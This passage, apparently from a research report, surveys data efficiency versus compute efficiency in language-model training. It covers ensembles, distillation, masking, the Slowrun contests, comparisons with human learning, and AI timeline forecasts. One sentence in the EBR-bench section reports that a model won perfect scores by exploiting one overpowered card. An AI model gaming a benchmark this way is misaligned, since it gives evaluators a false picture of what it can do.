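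Patel and Han describe the gains from data and recipes as mostly independent, which seems to contradict this. They base this on being able to predict 88 per cent of the variation in test scores by adding a fixed amount for each dataset and each recipe. But that result is about scores, not compute, and comes from one run per combination at about a third of the compute. The multipliers may also fail to compound partly because recipe gains depend on scale. The 2025 recipe needs only about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to match the baseline with 2025 data, but about 3 × 10¹⁸ with 2019 data. If newer recipes help smaller runs less, the joint gain will be smaller than the product of the separate gains.

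#### Limits of the data experiment

The result depends partly on the choice of tests. Models trained on The Pile, a dataset that includes patents, court opinions and computer code, did worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. This may only mean that multiple-choice questions in ordinary English don't test knowledge of patents or code. Tests of programming or mathematics could have produced a different ranking.

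Scale could also change the comparison. Small models can learn only a limited amount, so the choice of training pages matters a lot. A large model may gain more from a big, varied collection than from repeated training on a small, carefully filtered one. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study with runs of 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP in which most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another in compute efficiency, although the study claimed a tenfold gain for its own new dataset. They also mention Patel and Han's result as a sign that recent datasets might have a larger effect.

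Larger runs might also make recipes look more important. Patel and Han think many new designs were valuable mainly because they made large training runs possible. A technique that prevents a run on thousands of chips from failing may have a multiplier close to 1 in a small experiment, where the older recipe doesn't fail. Experiments with short texts also miss most of the benefit of techniques for handling long ones. These omissions may partly explain why the joint rate of 1.57 a year is about half Ho and colleagues' estimate of 3.

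The experiment gives little evidence about the effects of running out of text. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP needs about 6 billion tokens, and even OpenWebText has about 9 billion. Runs of this size don't need more text, so the factor of 12 comes from better text rather than more of it. Most of the newer datasets are selected from the same archive of web pages, Common Crawl, and filtering can't keep improving a fixed archive forever. Patel and Han did not test text written by other models or by paid experts, which could keep improving after filtering reaches its limit.

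#### What this implies for data efficiency

Better text improves data quality, not data efficiency, so only the newer recipes in Patel and Han's experiment could have improved data efficiency. If the number of tokens per parameter stays the same, the recipes' compute multiplier of 3.7 over six years corresponds to a data multiplier of √3.7, or about 1.9, which is 11 per cent a year. This estimate is rough because the best number of tokens per parameter may have changed between recipes, but it is far below the factor of about 2.5 a year by which effective data grows in Ho and colleagues' main regression, which includes the effect of better text.

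By the same calculation, the factor of 12 from better data is equivalent to a 3.5-fold reduction in training text. But if a filter keeps only one page in ten, a developer who needs 3.5 times less filtered text has to collect almost three times as much raw text as before.

Even the estimate of 11 per cent a year may be a poor guide to how much text a developer could save if it tried to. Gundlach et al. and Patel and Han both looked for the least compute a recipe needed to reach a given performance, and both had enough text for every run. In experiments like these, a method that saves text by using more compute, like recipe Y, counts as worse.

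## Experiments that fix the data and let compute grow

To find out how much text a developer could save, researchers have to fix the dataset, let each recipe use as much compute as it can, and compare the lowest losses. Since September 2025, several groups have done this with language models trained on 100 million to 1.6 billion tokens. Their best recipes match older ones with 2 to 13 times less text, mostly by training many models and averaging their predictions. The larger savings take far more compute, and all of these datasets are tiny by commercial standards.

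### Pre-training under infinite compute

Kim and colleagues took 200 million tokens from DCLM, a public collection of web text. They began with what they call the standard recipe, which uses extra compute to train a larger model or make more passes over the text. Both eventually made the model worse. With too many passes, the model overfitted, meaning that it memorised its training text, and its loss on new text rose even as its loss on the training text kept falling. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, and the lowest loss the team could reach was 3.75. Muennighoff's team had excluded most of its overfitted runs when fitting its 2023 formula for repeated text.

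The first improvement was stronger weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, so that a model keeps only the patterns that the text continues to reinforce. Kim's team tuned it separately for each model size, together with the number of passes and the size of the training steps. The best setting for the largest models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual 0.1. Larger models then did consistently better, and their losses followed this curve, with N in billions of parameters:

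L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

By this estimate, a single model of unlimited size would reach 3.43. The model with 1.4 billion parameters is already within 0.04 of that, so making it bigger would help little.

The second improvement was to train an ensemble, a group of models trained separately whose predictions are averaged. Each model had its own random starting point and order of training examples. Three models with 300 million parameters each achieved a loss below 3.43, the estimated limit for one model of any size. The estimated limit for an unlimited number of these small models was 3.34. It fell to 3.27 when each model made twice as many passes over the data, more than would be best for a model used alone, with half the weight decay. If both the number of models and their size could grow without limit, the estimated loss would be 3.17.

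Earlier theoretical work by Allen-Zhu and Li may explain this. If a text contains several clues to the right answer, a single model tends to rely on one, while models trained separately pick up different ones. Consistent with this, Kim's team found that ten models trained jointly, as parts of one large model, beat a single model by only 0.02.

To turn losses into data multipliers, the team also ran the standard recipe on 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a curve to its best losses, which serves the same purpose as Slowrun's nanochat curve. The standard recipe would need 2.29 times as much text to match the limit for a single well-regularised model, and 5.17 times as much to match the limit for ensembles. Both figures depend on extrapolating to infinite model size, and the second also to an infinite number of models. The best single model and the best ensemble the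 team trained had multipliers of 2.09 and 3.75.

#### What the savings cost in compute

The model sizes and numbers of passes are enough for a rough estimate of compute. In a revised version of their paper, Kim and colleagues report four passes for the best standard model.

| Recipe | Passes | Training compute | Data multiplier | Compute relative to standard recipe at equal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
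| Standard, 600 million parameters | 4 | 2.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1 | 1 |
| Strong weight decay, 1.4 billion parameters | 8 | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2.09 | 2.2 |
| Ensemble of five such models | 16 | 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 3.75 | 12 |
| Estimated limit | Not fixed | Unlimited | 5.17 | Unlimited |

The last column compares each recipe with a standard model that reaches the same loss by using more text, assuming this model also makes four passes. The ensemble's figure is 16 passes because the team usually doubles the number of passes for ensemble members. If these members made only eight passes, the ensemble would need 6 times the standard recipe's compute instead of 12.

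Halving the text therefore roughly doubles the compute. Going from a multiplier of 2.09 to 3.75 takes another five or six times as much.

The baseline, the best standard model, is also much larger than a compute-optimal model. At 20 tokens per parameter, the compute-optimal size for 200 million tokens is 10 million parameters, and the baseline is 60 times that. It already achieves much of the reduction in data that the Chinchilla formula predicts from enlarging a model, so the multipliers in the table are in addition to that reduction.

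#### Distillation and test results

An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, because every member has to process every token. Kim's team avoided this by using an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models as teachers. The teachers generated new text, and the team trained a single student model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original. The ensemble had a loss of 3.32 and the student reached 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size trained in the ordinary way with strong weight decay. The student takes no more compute to run than any other model of its size, but it processed 33 billion tokens in training. This took about 20 times the compute used to train the best standard model, not counting the compute used for the teachers.

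A model can improve on a teacher no larger than itself. A teacher trained only on the same 200 million tokens had a loss of 3.71, and a student trained on those tokens plus text the teacher generated reached 3.44. The original tokens were necessary, since a student trained only on the teacher's text ended up at 4.07.

The best ensemble also scored about 9 per cent higher than the best standard model on three sets of easy questions. In a separate experiment, the team continued training Meta's Llama 3.2 3B on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on the full 73-billion-token dataset averaged 39.2 per cent.

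The team counts this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, but the comparison favours the ensemble because the model trained on 73 billion tokens kept the settings from an earlier study. Using smaller batches of examples alone raised the score of a single model trained on 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5 per cent, and the same change might have helped the larger run.

### Diffusion models and masked text

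Diffusion language models learn by filling in tokens hidden at random places in a text, instead of predicting the next token. Each pass hides different tokens, so the model has new predictions to make even when the text is repeated. Ni et al. and Prabhudesai et al. reported in 2025 that diffusion models do better than next-token models when text is scarce and both make many passes over it.

Xu and colleagues dispute the explanation. Both earlier studies had used the weak conventional weight decay of 0.1. Xu's team trained both kinds on 100 million tokens, with these results for models of 257 million parameters:

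| Weight decay | Next-token model | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

With conventional settings, the diffusion model performs clearly better, as the earlier studies found. Strong weight decay improves both models and removes the gap. The results were similar for models with 140 million and 664 million parameters.

This does not show that next-token models are better. Only an upper bound on a diffusion model's loss can be calculated, so its true loss may be lower than 3.48. Xu's team also tuned the weight decay for the next-token models and reused it for the diffusion models. The evidence suggests that the two are about equal at this scale, and that most of the diffusion models' reported advantage came from comparing them with poorly regularised next-token models.

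Random masking still seems useful in itself, because repeated data doesn't degrade diffusion models the way it degrades next-token models trained with weak weight decay. Xu's team therefore added masking to ordinary training. At each step, the model predicts the next token once from the intact text and once from a copy with some tokens hidden, which makes it harder for the model to rely on memorised passages. This lowered the loss at every model size, by 0.006 at 72 million parameters and by 0.03 at 1.4 billion. The team estimates the method helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much text.

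Processing each text twice roughly doubles the compute per step. A developer who could get 1.3 times as much text instead would need about 1.3 times the compute, so masking takes around 1.5 times as much compute as adding text to reach the same loss. Xu and colleagues explicitly present masking as a way to improve data efficiency, not compute efficiency.

### The speedrun and Slowrun contests

The NanoGPT speedrun and Slowrun contests let many people try out techniques on the same task, one for speed and the other for the lowest loss on 100 million tokens. According to Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), Slowrun also has tracks with time limits, which show how much each additional hour of compute is worth. These were the records in early May 2026:

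| Time limit on eight H100 processors | First entry | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 3.428 | 3.332 |
| 1 hour | 3.402 | 3.195 |
| 2 hours | 3.203 | 3.144 |
| Unlimited | 3.402 | 3.001 |

The record in the unlimited track took 68 hours on 32 processors, which is 136 times the processor time allowed in the two-hour track, and lowered the loss by a further 0.14. Even the one-hour track allows about 100 times the compute that nanochat uses for a single pass over the same text.

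#### Which techniques win

Entrants in the one-hour track lowered the loss by 0.2 in two months with the same text and nearly the same training time. They shuffled the text before every pass, added connections between early and late layers, ran some middle layers several times, averaged the parameters from different points in training, and had the model predict several tokens ahead. Since the text and the time are both limited, these changes improve both data and compute efficiency, at least for models of this size. Some of the gain may be specific to the contest, because entrants choose their changes by the same validation loss that decides the winner.

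Ensembles dominate the unlimited track. Training eight models instead of one lowered the loss from 3.402 to 3.264, but took almost nine times as long. Entrants then trained each new model partly to imitate the previous one, and later increased the number of models to 20. None of this would help in the speedrun, where training a second model adds to the measured time. Faster low-level code can win the speedrun without lowering the loss achievable with a given text.

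Slowrun and the speedrun nevertheless overlap considerably. Slowrun's code builds on nanochat, which took many ideas from the speedrun. Q Labs also acknowledges that the speedrun has produced real gains in data efficiency, because using less text is one way to finish sooner. According to the speedrun's instructions, as copied on Trendshift, entrants download only 800 million tokens.

In March 2026, a Slowrun entry reached a loss of 3.278 in 56 minutes, almost exactly the speedrun's 3.28 target. The speedrun record at that time was 1.43 minutes on the same number of processors. The Slowrun entry therefore took at least 39 times as long and used up to seven eighths less text. The two losses may not be strictly comparable, since they depend on how each contest splits text into tokens and which documents it uses for testing.

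#### The price of a tenfold saving

On 19 March 2026, Q Labs announced a data efficiency multiplier of 10. It used an ensemble of ten models with 1.8 billion parameters each, 18 billion in total, or 180 parameters for every token of training text. The multiplier is twice what Kim's team estimated even for unlimited compute, partly because the baselines differ. Slowrun's multiplier is relative to nanochat, while Kim's baseline is a standard recipe that already repeats the text and uses a very large model.

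The entry took about 44 hours on 16 processors. Nanochat takes about 30 seconds on eight processors for one pass over 100 million tokens, so a pass over a billion tokens would take 5 minutes with the same model, or 50 minutes if the model were also ten times larger. Using a tenth of the text therefore took between 100 and 1,000 times as much processor time.

Later work reduced the compute needed. *q0* starts from a baseline of eight models that each make 32 passes over the text, 256 in total, and reaches a data efficiency of 10. Its method trains a single model and saves a copy every two passes, instead of training every model from scratch. After each copy, it raises the size of the training steps and then lowers it again, which moves the model away from its previous solution and lets it settle into another. Each new copy also learns from the predictions of the one before. Finally, the method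 uses a small set of held-out text, which is strictly speaking extra data, to set each copy's weight in the average.

With these changes, 56 passes matched the baseline's 256, a reduction by a factor of 4.6. The compute saving is smaller because the earlier copy also has to process the text while it acts as a teacher. If this adds a third to the compute, the saving is a factor of about 3.5. *q0* therefore improves both compute and data efficiency relative to an ordinary ensemble, although it still uses far more compute than training once on plentiful text.

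Further passes improved data efficiency only slightly. It was about 12 at 256 passes and 12.9 at 960. On three question-answering tests, the average score rose from 64.4 per cent for the baseline to 66.0 per cent for the longest run, which *q0* converts into data efficiencies of 12.2 and 16. Each test has a standard error of about one percentage point, so these conversions are much less reliable than those based on loss.

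#### Older contests with fixed data

BabyLM, which began in 2023, limits entrants to the amount and type of text a child might plausibly encounter, at most 100 million words. Samip Dahal of Q Labs said on Hacker News that Slowrun differs from BabyLM mainly in emphasizing the use of more compute to improve data efficiency. A BabyLM entry may therefore do well through a better design or better use of the text, without much extra compute.

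Researchers on game-playing systems had already limited data in the same way, comparing the scores that algorithms reach after a fixed number of frames. Much of the gain there also came from more computation per frame, as with the adapted versions of Rainbow.

### Savings in text, compute or both

Changes to the network's design and the order of training examples are the best candidates for improving both measures, because they lowered the loss in Slowrun's one-hour track without extra text or much extra time. The choice of optimiser may be another, since Q Labs found that Muon did better than three alternatives, including the widely used AdamW, when models made several passes over scarce text.

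Strong weight decay adds almost no computation per step, but Kim and colleagues found that the best setting falls as the amount of text grows and rises with model size. A developer training a compute-optimal model on plentiful text has less memorisation to prevent, and so gains less from strong weight decay. Smaller batches also helped when the amount of text was fixed. They leave the number of operations unchanged but keep processors less busy, which makes them unattractive to a developer who wants to finish training quickly.

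Ensembles, heavy repetition and masked copies of the text all use extra compute to make up for limited data. Distillation also uses extra compute during training, but it produces a smaller model that takes less compute to run. If that model will answer billions of questions, the compute saved at inference could outweigh the extra compute used in training.

### Whether the savings last at larger scale

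Kim's team found a multiplier of about 5 for ensembles at all four dataset sizes. To judge whether it would persist, they fitted a curve of the form L = E + A/D^α to each recipe's best losses. All the fitted exponents α were between 0.23 and 0.24, and all the floors E between 1.89 and 1.96. If two recipes have the same exponent and floor, the multiplier is the same for any amount of text:

(A of the old recipe / A of the new recipe)^(1/α)

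For example, with an exponent of 0.235 and a floor of 1.92, the standard recipe's loss of 3.75 is 1.83 above the floor, and the ensemble limit of 3.17 is 1.25 above it. The ratio of these two gaps is 1.46, and 1.46^(1/0.235) is about 5. The team argues that the floors should be equal, because any good recipe with unlimited text and compute would reach the same loss, set by the unpredictability of the text itself.

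The fits can't confirm this, because small differences between the floors have a large effect at Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, almost 900 times the largest dataset in these experiments. If the standard recipe's floor were 1.89 and the ensembles' 1.96, the multiplier would shrink from about 5 at 200 million tokens to 1.2 at 1.4 trillion. If the floors were swapped, it would grow to nearly 50. Both cases are within the range of the fitted values, which Kim and colleagues expect to be noisy.

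Other evidence is mixed. Experiments by Qin and colleagues imply that repeating or paraphrasing text helps less as models grow, but they did not test distillation or combinations of methods. Xu's team found that masking helped large models more than small ones, though only with 100 million tokens of text. Paraphrasing is the only method here that developers have already used in some of the strongest open models, according to Kim and colleagues, but that doesn't show how much original text it saved. Q Labs calls it an open question whether Slowrun's winning techniques work at larger scale.

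Compute would be an obstacle even if the multipliers held. If a developer with 1.4 trillion tokens copied the ensemble of five models in the same proportions, with seven parameters per token and 16 passes over the data, each model would have about 10 trillion parameters. Training all five would take about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, some 11,000 times as much as Chinchilla. Training a single larger model with strong weight decay would be more realistic, but in Kim's experiments this only halved the text needed.

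## Comparing models with human learners

The best recipes in those experiments matched older ones with as little as one-thirteenth of the text. People seem to do far better still, since the number of words an adult has heard and read is a tiny fraction of the number in a frontier model's training set. People also seem to need less computation than a frontier training run, but by a much smaller and less certain factor.

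### The gap in text and the gap in compute

Dwarkesh Patel made the comparison for text in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026). He assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over 18 years, at 16 waking hours a day, that adds up to about 210 million words, which Patel rounds to 200 million tokens. He puts the training sets of frontier models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens and calls the difference "close to a million fold".

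That description fits only the top of his range. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times 200 million, and a ratio of a million would require 200 trillion tokens. A 2026 essay on LessWrong, an online forum, lists the training sets of several leading open models at 15 to 40 trillion tokens, which gives ratios of 75,000 to 200,000.

The usual starting point for comparing compute is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. At that speed, a brain would perform about 6 × 10²³ FLOP in its first 20 years (about 630 million seconds). Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, the largest training run it knows of, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 800 times as much.

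| Assumed speed of the brain | Operations in 20 years | Grok 4's training compute relative to the brain's |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP per second | 6 × 10²¹ | 80,000 times as much |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | 6 × 10²³ | 800 times as much |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | 6 × 10²⁵ | 8 times as much |
| 10²¹ FLOP per second | 6 × 10²⁹ | About 1,300 times less |

Carlsmith finds it plausible that a computer would need between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and thinks it less than 10 per cent likely that it would need more than 10²¹. These estimates don't cover training, which he notes takes much more compute than running an AI system. The lifetime totals are therefore right only if the same speed is also enough for the brain's learning. The figure for Grok 4 is uncertain too, because Epoch AI had to estimate it from vague public statements by xAI, the model's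 developer.

With the central values, a model trains on at least 50,000 times as much text as a person but uses about 800 times as much compute. The brain would then perform between 60 and 1,250 times as many operations per word as the model does per token. Much of this computation supports seeing, moving and other functions besides learning from words. By these estimates, people use less text and less compute than models, whereas recipe Y reduced only the amount of text.

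Neither ratio is strictly an efficiency multiplier, because that would require models and people to perform equally well. A frontier model can write in dozens of languages and answer medical and legal questions that most adults can't, and some of its extra training text goes toward that breadth. Most adults, however, can learn practical jobs that AI systems still can't do.

### Objections to the comparison of text

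#### Evolution and earlier experience

A language model starts from random parameters, while a newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution. But Patel argues that the genome is too small to contain a trained network. It has about 3 billion base pairs, each worth two bits, so it can hold at most about 0.75 gigabytes, whereas a frontier model takes up terabytes. He thinks evolution more likely supplied good settings and goals for learning, leaving children to learn the rest.

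The LessWrong essay suggests that whatever explains human data efficiency must be compact enough to fit in the genome. It argues that the brain probably doesn't have a much better rule for adjusting its connections, because learning rules modelled on biology have not matched standard methods on large networks. It considers inborn curiosity a better candidate. Agent57, which earns extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human score on all 57 Atari games in a common test set. Byrnes doubts that rewards explain much of the gap between models and humans, and attributes it mostly to an undiscovered form of model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to predict the results of its actions and uses those predictions to plan.

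People also bring years of their own experience to any new task. In a 2018 experiment, Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple platform game so that players could no longer recognise things like ladders and monsters. Players took over 20 minutes to finish the disguised version, compared with under 2 minutes for the original. Comparisons that count only the hours spent on a new task therefore exaggerate how quickly people learn.

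Patel allows for this in his driving example. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice, but Patel estimates that even if the teenager's first 16 years count as training, Tesla and Waymo have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. Those 16 years include about 93,000 waking hours. The essay reports that Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its software, which at 30 miles an hour would take about 3,600 times as long as those waking hours. Waymo's 200 million miles on public roads would take only about 70 times as long, although Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles.

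The essay attributes much of this gap to the limited memory of the car's computer. Tesla's has 16 gigabytes, enough for about 32 billion parameters, while the brain has around 150 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells. A smaller model needs more data to perform as well. Byrnes disagrees, arguing that no known algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one existed, he says, somebody would have used it, because that would be much easier than what Tesla and Waymo have done. The essay gives a 60 per cent chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing algorithm could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Neither Byrnes nor the essay has experimental evidence at anything like the necessary scale.

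#### Sight, sound and touch

Children learn from far more than words. Patel estimates that everything a person senses by adulthood would come to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. Counting 100 billion tokens of experience reduces the gap with a training set of 100 trillion tokens to a factor of 1,000, about the same as the central estimate for compute.

The essay's calculation reverses the gap, giving a 12-year-old 15 times as much data as a model trained on 40 trillion tokens. It assumes that each eye has about a million nerve fibres carrying 10 bits a second each, and that the second eye adds only a fifth to the information from the first. Over the 200 million seconds a child is awake before the age of 12, this comes to 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits. The model's training set, at about 4 bits per token, contains 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. If only words are counted, the model has had 400,000 times as much data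 as the child, who has heard about 100 million words.

Patel and Byrnes both reply that people born blind or deaf are just as intelligent as everyone else, so the volume of sensory data can't be what makes people capable. Byrnes adds that a fair count would include the images that frontier models train on. He thinks, without having checked, that more than 99 per cent of sensory data is visual. If so, a child born blind has received less than 2.4 × 10¹³ bits by the age of 12, at most a seventh of the amount in the training set.

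A factor of seven is still far smaller than 50,000. Blind people show that vision is not essential, but a blind child also learns from sound, touch and movement, so their example doesn't show that words alone are enough. Bits are also a crude measure, because much of what the eye sends to the brain repeats what it sent a moment earlier, and people may learn more from a bit of explanatory text than from a bit of scenery.

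#### The size of the brain

Larger models need less text to reach the same performance, and the brain may be much larger than any of them. Patel estimates that the brain has 100 trillion synapses, compared with roughly 5 trillion parameters for a frontier model. The essay uses 150 trillion synapses, about 15 times the rumoured size of Claude Mythos, one of the largest models. It argues that the brain is more limited in how much it can experience in a lifetime than in how many synapses it can have. A brain with 150 trillion synapses that encounters 200 million words has 750,000 synapses per word, whereas a compute-optimal model has about one parameter for every 20 tokens.

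Patel responds that a tenfold reduction in data, the most the Chinchilla formula allows, would still leave a gap of at least 5,000-fold. The formula is weak evidence about systems with as many parameters relative to their training data as a brain, but later formulas and experiments haven't shown reductions anywhere near a factor of thousands either.

Equating synapses with parameters is also only a guess. Byrnes accepts that the brain could in principle be like an enormous language model, and that this would explain why it needs less data. He rejects the idea because the brain keeps learning throughout life, doesn't learn by directly imitating recorded outputs, and has circuits that look nothing like the layers of a Transformer.

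#### Mental replay

People can rehearse a conversation or a chess position in their heads, so they may learn more from each experience than a count of experiences suggests. AI systems can do something similar. Dreamer 4 learned from 2,500 hours of recorded play to predict what happens in the video game Minecraft, then practised inside its own predictions. It learned to obtain diamonds, which takes thousands of steps, without playing the real game. It did much better than earlier systems that used 100 times as much data.

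EfficientZero V2 plans with a learned model of the game and repeatedly reanalyses old experience. After about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, its average score was more than twice the human baseline. It beat people on 15 of the games but did very badly on some that require long exploration. In Private Eye, for example, it scored 100 and people scored about 70,000.

Byrnes thinks replay is useful to a developer with little data and plenty of compute, but mostly irrelevant to comparing people with machines. AlphaZero learned chess by playing 40 million games against itself. Even if it could have learned the rules from 100 real games and imagined the rest, Byrnes would still consider the 40 million important for understanding how it learns. People also pay little attention to the outside world while replaying a memory, so replay takes the place of new experience. The lifetime estimate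 of the brain's compute counts every second, so it already includes both replay and new experience.

The essay predicts that most methods that narrow the gap will use more compute on each example, as replay does. Byrnes expects much better algorithms, and has guessed that one consumer gaming processor would be enough to train a human-level system from scratch. The essay estimates that this would take at least 1,000 times more compute than the best such processor can provide. Carlsmith's central estimate gives Byrnes some support, because it puts the brain at the speed of ten V100 processors, which cost about $10,000 each in 2020. But it only shows what might be possible with the right software, which Carlsmith warns may be very hard to create.

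#### Learning within a prompt

The essay suggests comparing an adult with a trained model. Such a model can often pick up a new notation from one example, or use an unfamiliar programming library after reading its documentation once. The prompt changes the signals inside the network but not its parameters, and the model can use those signals because of what it learned in training. On this view, the trillions of training tokens correspond to everything a person brings to a new task, and the prompt corresponds to the task itself.

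Patel objects that trained models still need huge amounts of data to become good at new skills. Companies that supply AI developers with training data advertise for people to do tasks such as converting old documents into polished Word files and writing realistic securities filings. He estimates that each skill requires at least hundreds of experts. A model may attempt each practice task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student would do it once or twice. Patel doesn't measure how much of this data is necessary, and developers with large budgets may buy more than they need. But they would have little reason to spend billions of dollars a year on it if a few examples in a prompt worked as well.

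### Tests of learning after training

Two recent benchmarks measure how quickly trained models learn unfamiliar tasks. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. It measures experience by the number of actions the player takes. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, out of a group of about 500 members of the public.

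*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in September 2026, reports that the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, had expected that people would still need fewer actions even after AI systems could complete the games. These results came from a set-up that preserved the model's hidden reasoning between turns, in which its best score was 99.9 per cent. Its best score was 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write.

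Among newer models, ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent in November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7 per cent. The table doesn't specify the test set-up, but its figure for GPT-6 matches the one with preserved reasoning, so these scores shouldn't be compared with the 62.7 per cent. The games also have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most jobs.

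EBR-bench tests learning over a longer period, using the obscure board game Earthborne Rangers. It measures experience in whole playthroughs, each of which takes an experienced person two to four hours. A model plays ten times and can keep notes. It is scored out of 21 objectives, on the better of its last two playthroughs. Epoch AI launched the benchmark in July 2026 with *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), which reported no improvement even over 30 playthroughs. Epoch AI took this as evidence that models remain fairly limited by what they trained on.

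Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tests models on a card game. Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen of Epoch AI report that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one powerful card, which Epoch AI has since banned. A high score doesn't prove that a model learned from practice, since it may have played well from the start, so the benchmark compares runs of ten playthroughs with runs of only two. As of October 2026, the extra practice helped Claude Opus 5.5 complete five more objectives in one setting, and other frontier models two to three more.

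There is no directly comparable figure for people. Epoch AI recruited 15 people, 13 of whom finished, and measured their learning as the difference between their first two and last two scored attempts. The participants knew that their early attempts wouldn't count, which may have exaggerated their improvement. An outside audit found that the benchmark's memory and note-taking arrangements probably hold models back, and Epoch AI agrees that the benchmark may not show the most that models can learn.

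Both benchmarks count only what a model experiences after training, so they don't measure how efficiently it learned from its training data. Two models that learned a game equally fast would get the same score even if one had trained on 100 times as much text. A developer could raise a model's score by adding games to its training set, which would improve learning within a prompt but make the training set larger. The results weaken one part of Patel's case by showing that trained models can sometimes learn a new task with as little practice as a person, but they don't show that models can acquire the underlying abilities from less text.

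### When inefficient training still pays

Patel thinks models can be valuable without matching human data efficiency. A person who had to read every public code repository to become a competent programmer would never be worth training, because the training would take more than a lifetime and produce one worker. A developer trains a model once and can spread the cost over billions of sessions. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million. That is 49 cents per session over a billion sessions, or about 5 cents over ten billion.

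The argument depends on how often people will use what the model learned. Suppose teaching a model a skill takes $10 million of expert examples, and each use saves $20. The training pays for itself after 500,000 uses, which a common task in accounting or programming would easily reach. A procedure that one factory carries out 1,000 times a year would take 500 years to reach it. If the model needed 100 times fewer examples and the cost fell in proportion, the factory could recover its money after 5,000 uses, or five years.

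Spreading the cost also doesn't help when developers can't anticipate the task or collect enough data for it. Patel gives robotics as an example. A person can learn to operate a robot arm by remote control within hours, but millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not taught AI systems to do complex, open-ended physical work. He thinks many office jobs, including software engineering, also regularly involve problems far from anything in the training data. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

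The LessWrong essay draws a similar boundary, arguing that models could automate many jobs rapidly even if they always needed 100 times as much data as people. People would keep an advantage in work where collecting data, training a model and running it cost more than their wages, and where new situations arise faster than developers can train for them. That advantage would shrink if models became better at learning from a few examples in a prompt, even if they learned no more from their training data than before.

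## Forecasts of AI timelines under each measure

Most quantitative forecasts of when AI will match people across a wide range of work rely on compute efficiency. Forecasters project effective compute and find the year when it passes the amount they estimate such AI would require. They usually assume that developers will find enough data for training runs of that size.

### How timeline models use effective compute

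If physical compute grows by a factor of g each year and compute efficiency by a factor of s, effective compute grows by a factor of g × s. The time until effective compute reaches R times its present level is then

t = ln R / ln(g × s)

If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a thousandfold increase in effective compute takes 4.6 years without efficiency gains, but 2.7 years if compute efficiency also triples every year.

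#### Biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used this method to forecast transformative AI (TAI), which means AI with at least as large an impact as the industrial revolution. Cotra considered six hypotheses about the compute it would take. Three of them start from the speed of the human brain and use this formula:

training compute = F × H × M

F is the number of operations a model performs in place of one second of human thought. H is the horizon length, the number of seconds of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. M is the number of these stretches the model needs, and it increases with the model's number of parameters. According to Epoch AI's summary, the other hypotheses start from the computation performed by evolution, the computation performed by a brain growing to adulthood, or the size of the genome.

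Cotra put F at about 10¹⁶, ten times the central estimate for the brain, and the model's size at about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. The horizon length was the largest source of uncertainty, since Cotra found anything from one second to several years plausible. The median requirement ranged from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, depending on the horizon length.

Data enters this formula as H × M, the total experience a model needs. Dividing the two medians by F gives 10¹⁵ seconds (about 30 million years) and 10²² seconds (about 300 trillion years). The formula converts this experience into compute and sets no limit on how much of it developers can collect or simulate.

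For compute efficiency, Cotra lengthened the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown had measured on image classifiers, because researchers could directly optimise those classifiers for a well-defined test, which nobody could do for transformative AI. The resulting rate of improvement was about 30 per cent a year, and Cotra warned that this part of the model had received the least thought.

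Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares Cotra's assumptions with Epoch AI's later estimates. It finds that her assumptions were close on spending and hardware prices but far too low on efficiency, which grew about 200 per cent a year. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7 times a year instead of the 3.6 her assumptions implied. At a constant 3.6 times a year, an increase of twelve orders of magnitude takes 22 years, while at 10.7 it takes 12. The horizon length mattered less to the forecast date than the growth in effective compute, because even the full seven orders of magnitude between the shortest and longest horizons take only about seven years at the faster rate.

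Cotra's median date was around 2050. John Crox reran Tom Davidson's successor to Cotra's model with Epoch AI's figures and got 2030. That date agrees with many current forecasts, but it is too early to know whether it is right. Epoch AI's figures measure compute efficiency, so the earlier date doesn't show that data efficiency improved faster than Cotra expected.

#### The Direct Approach

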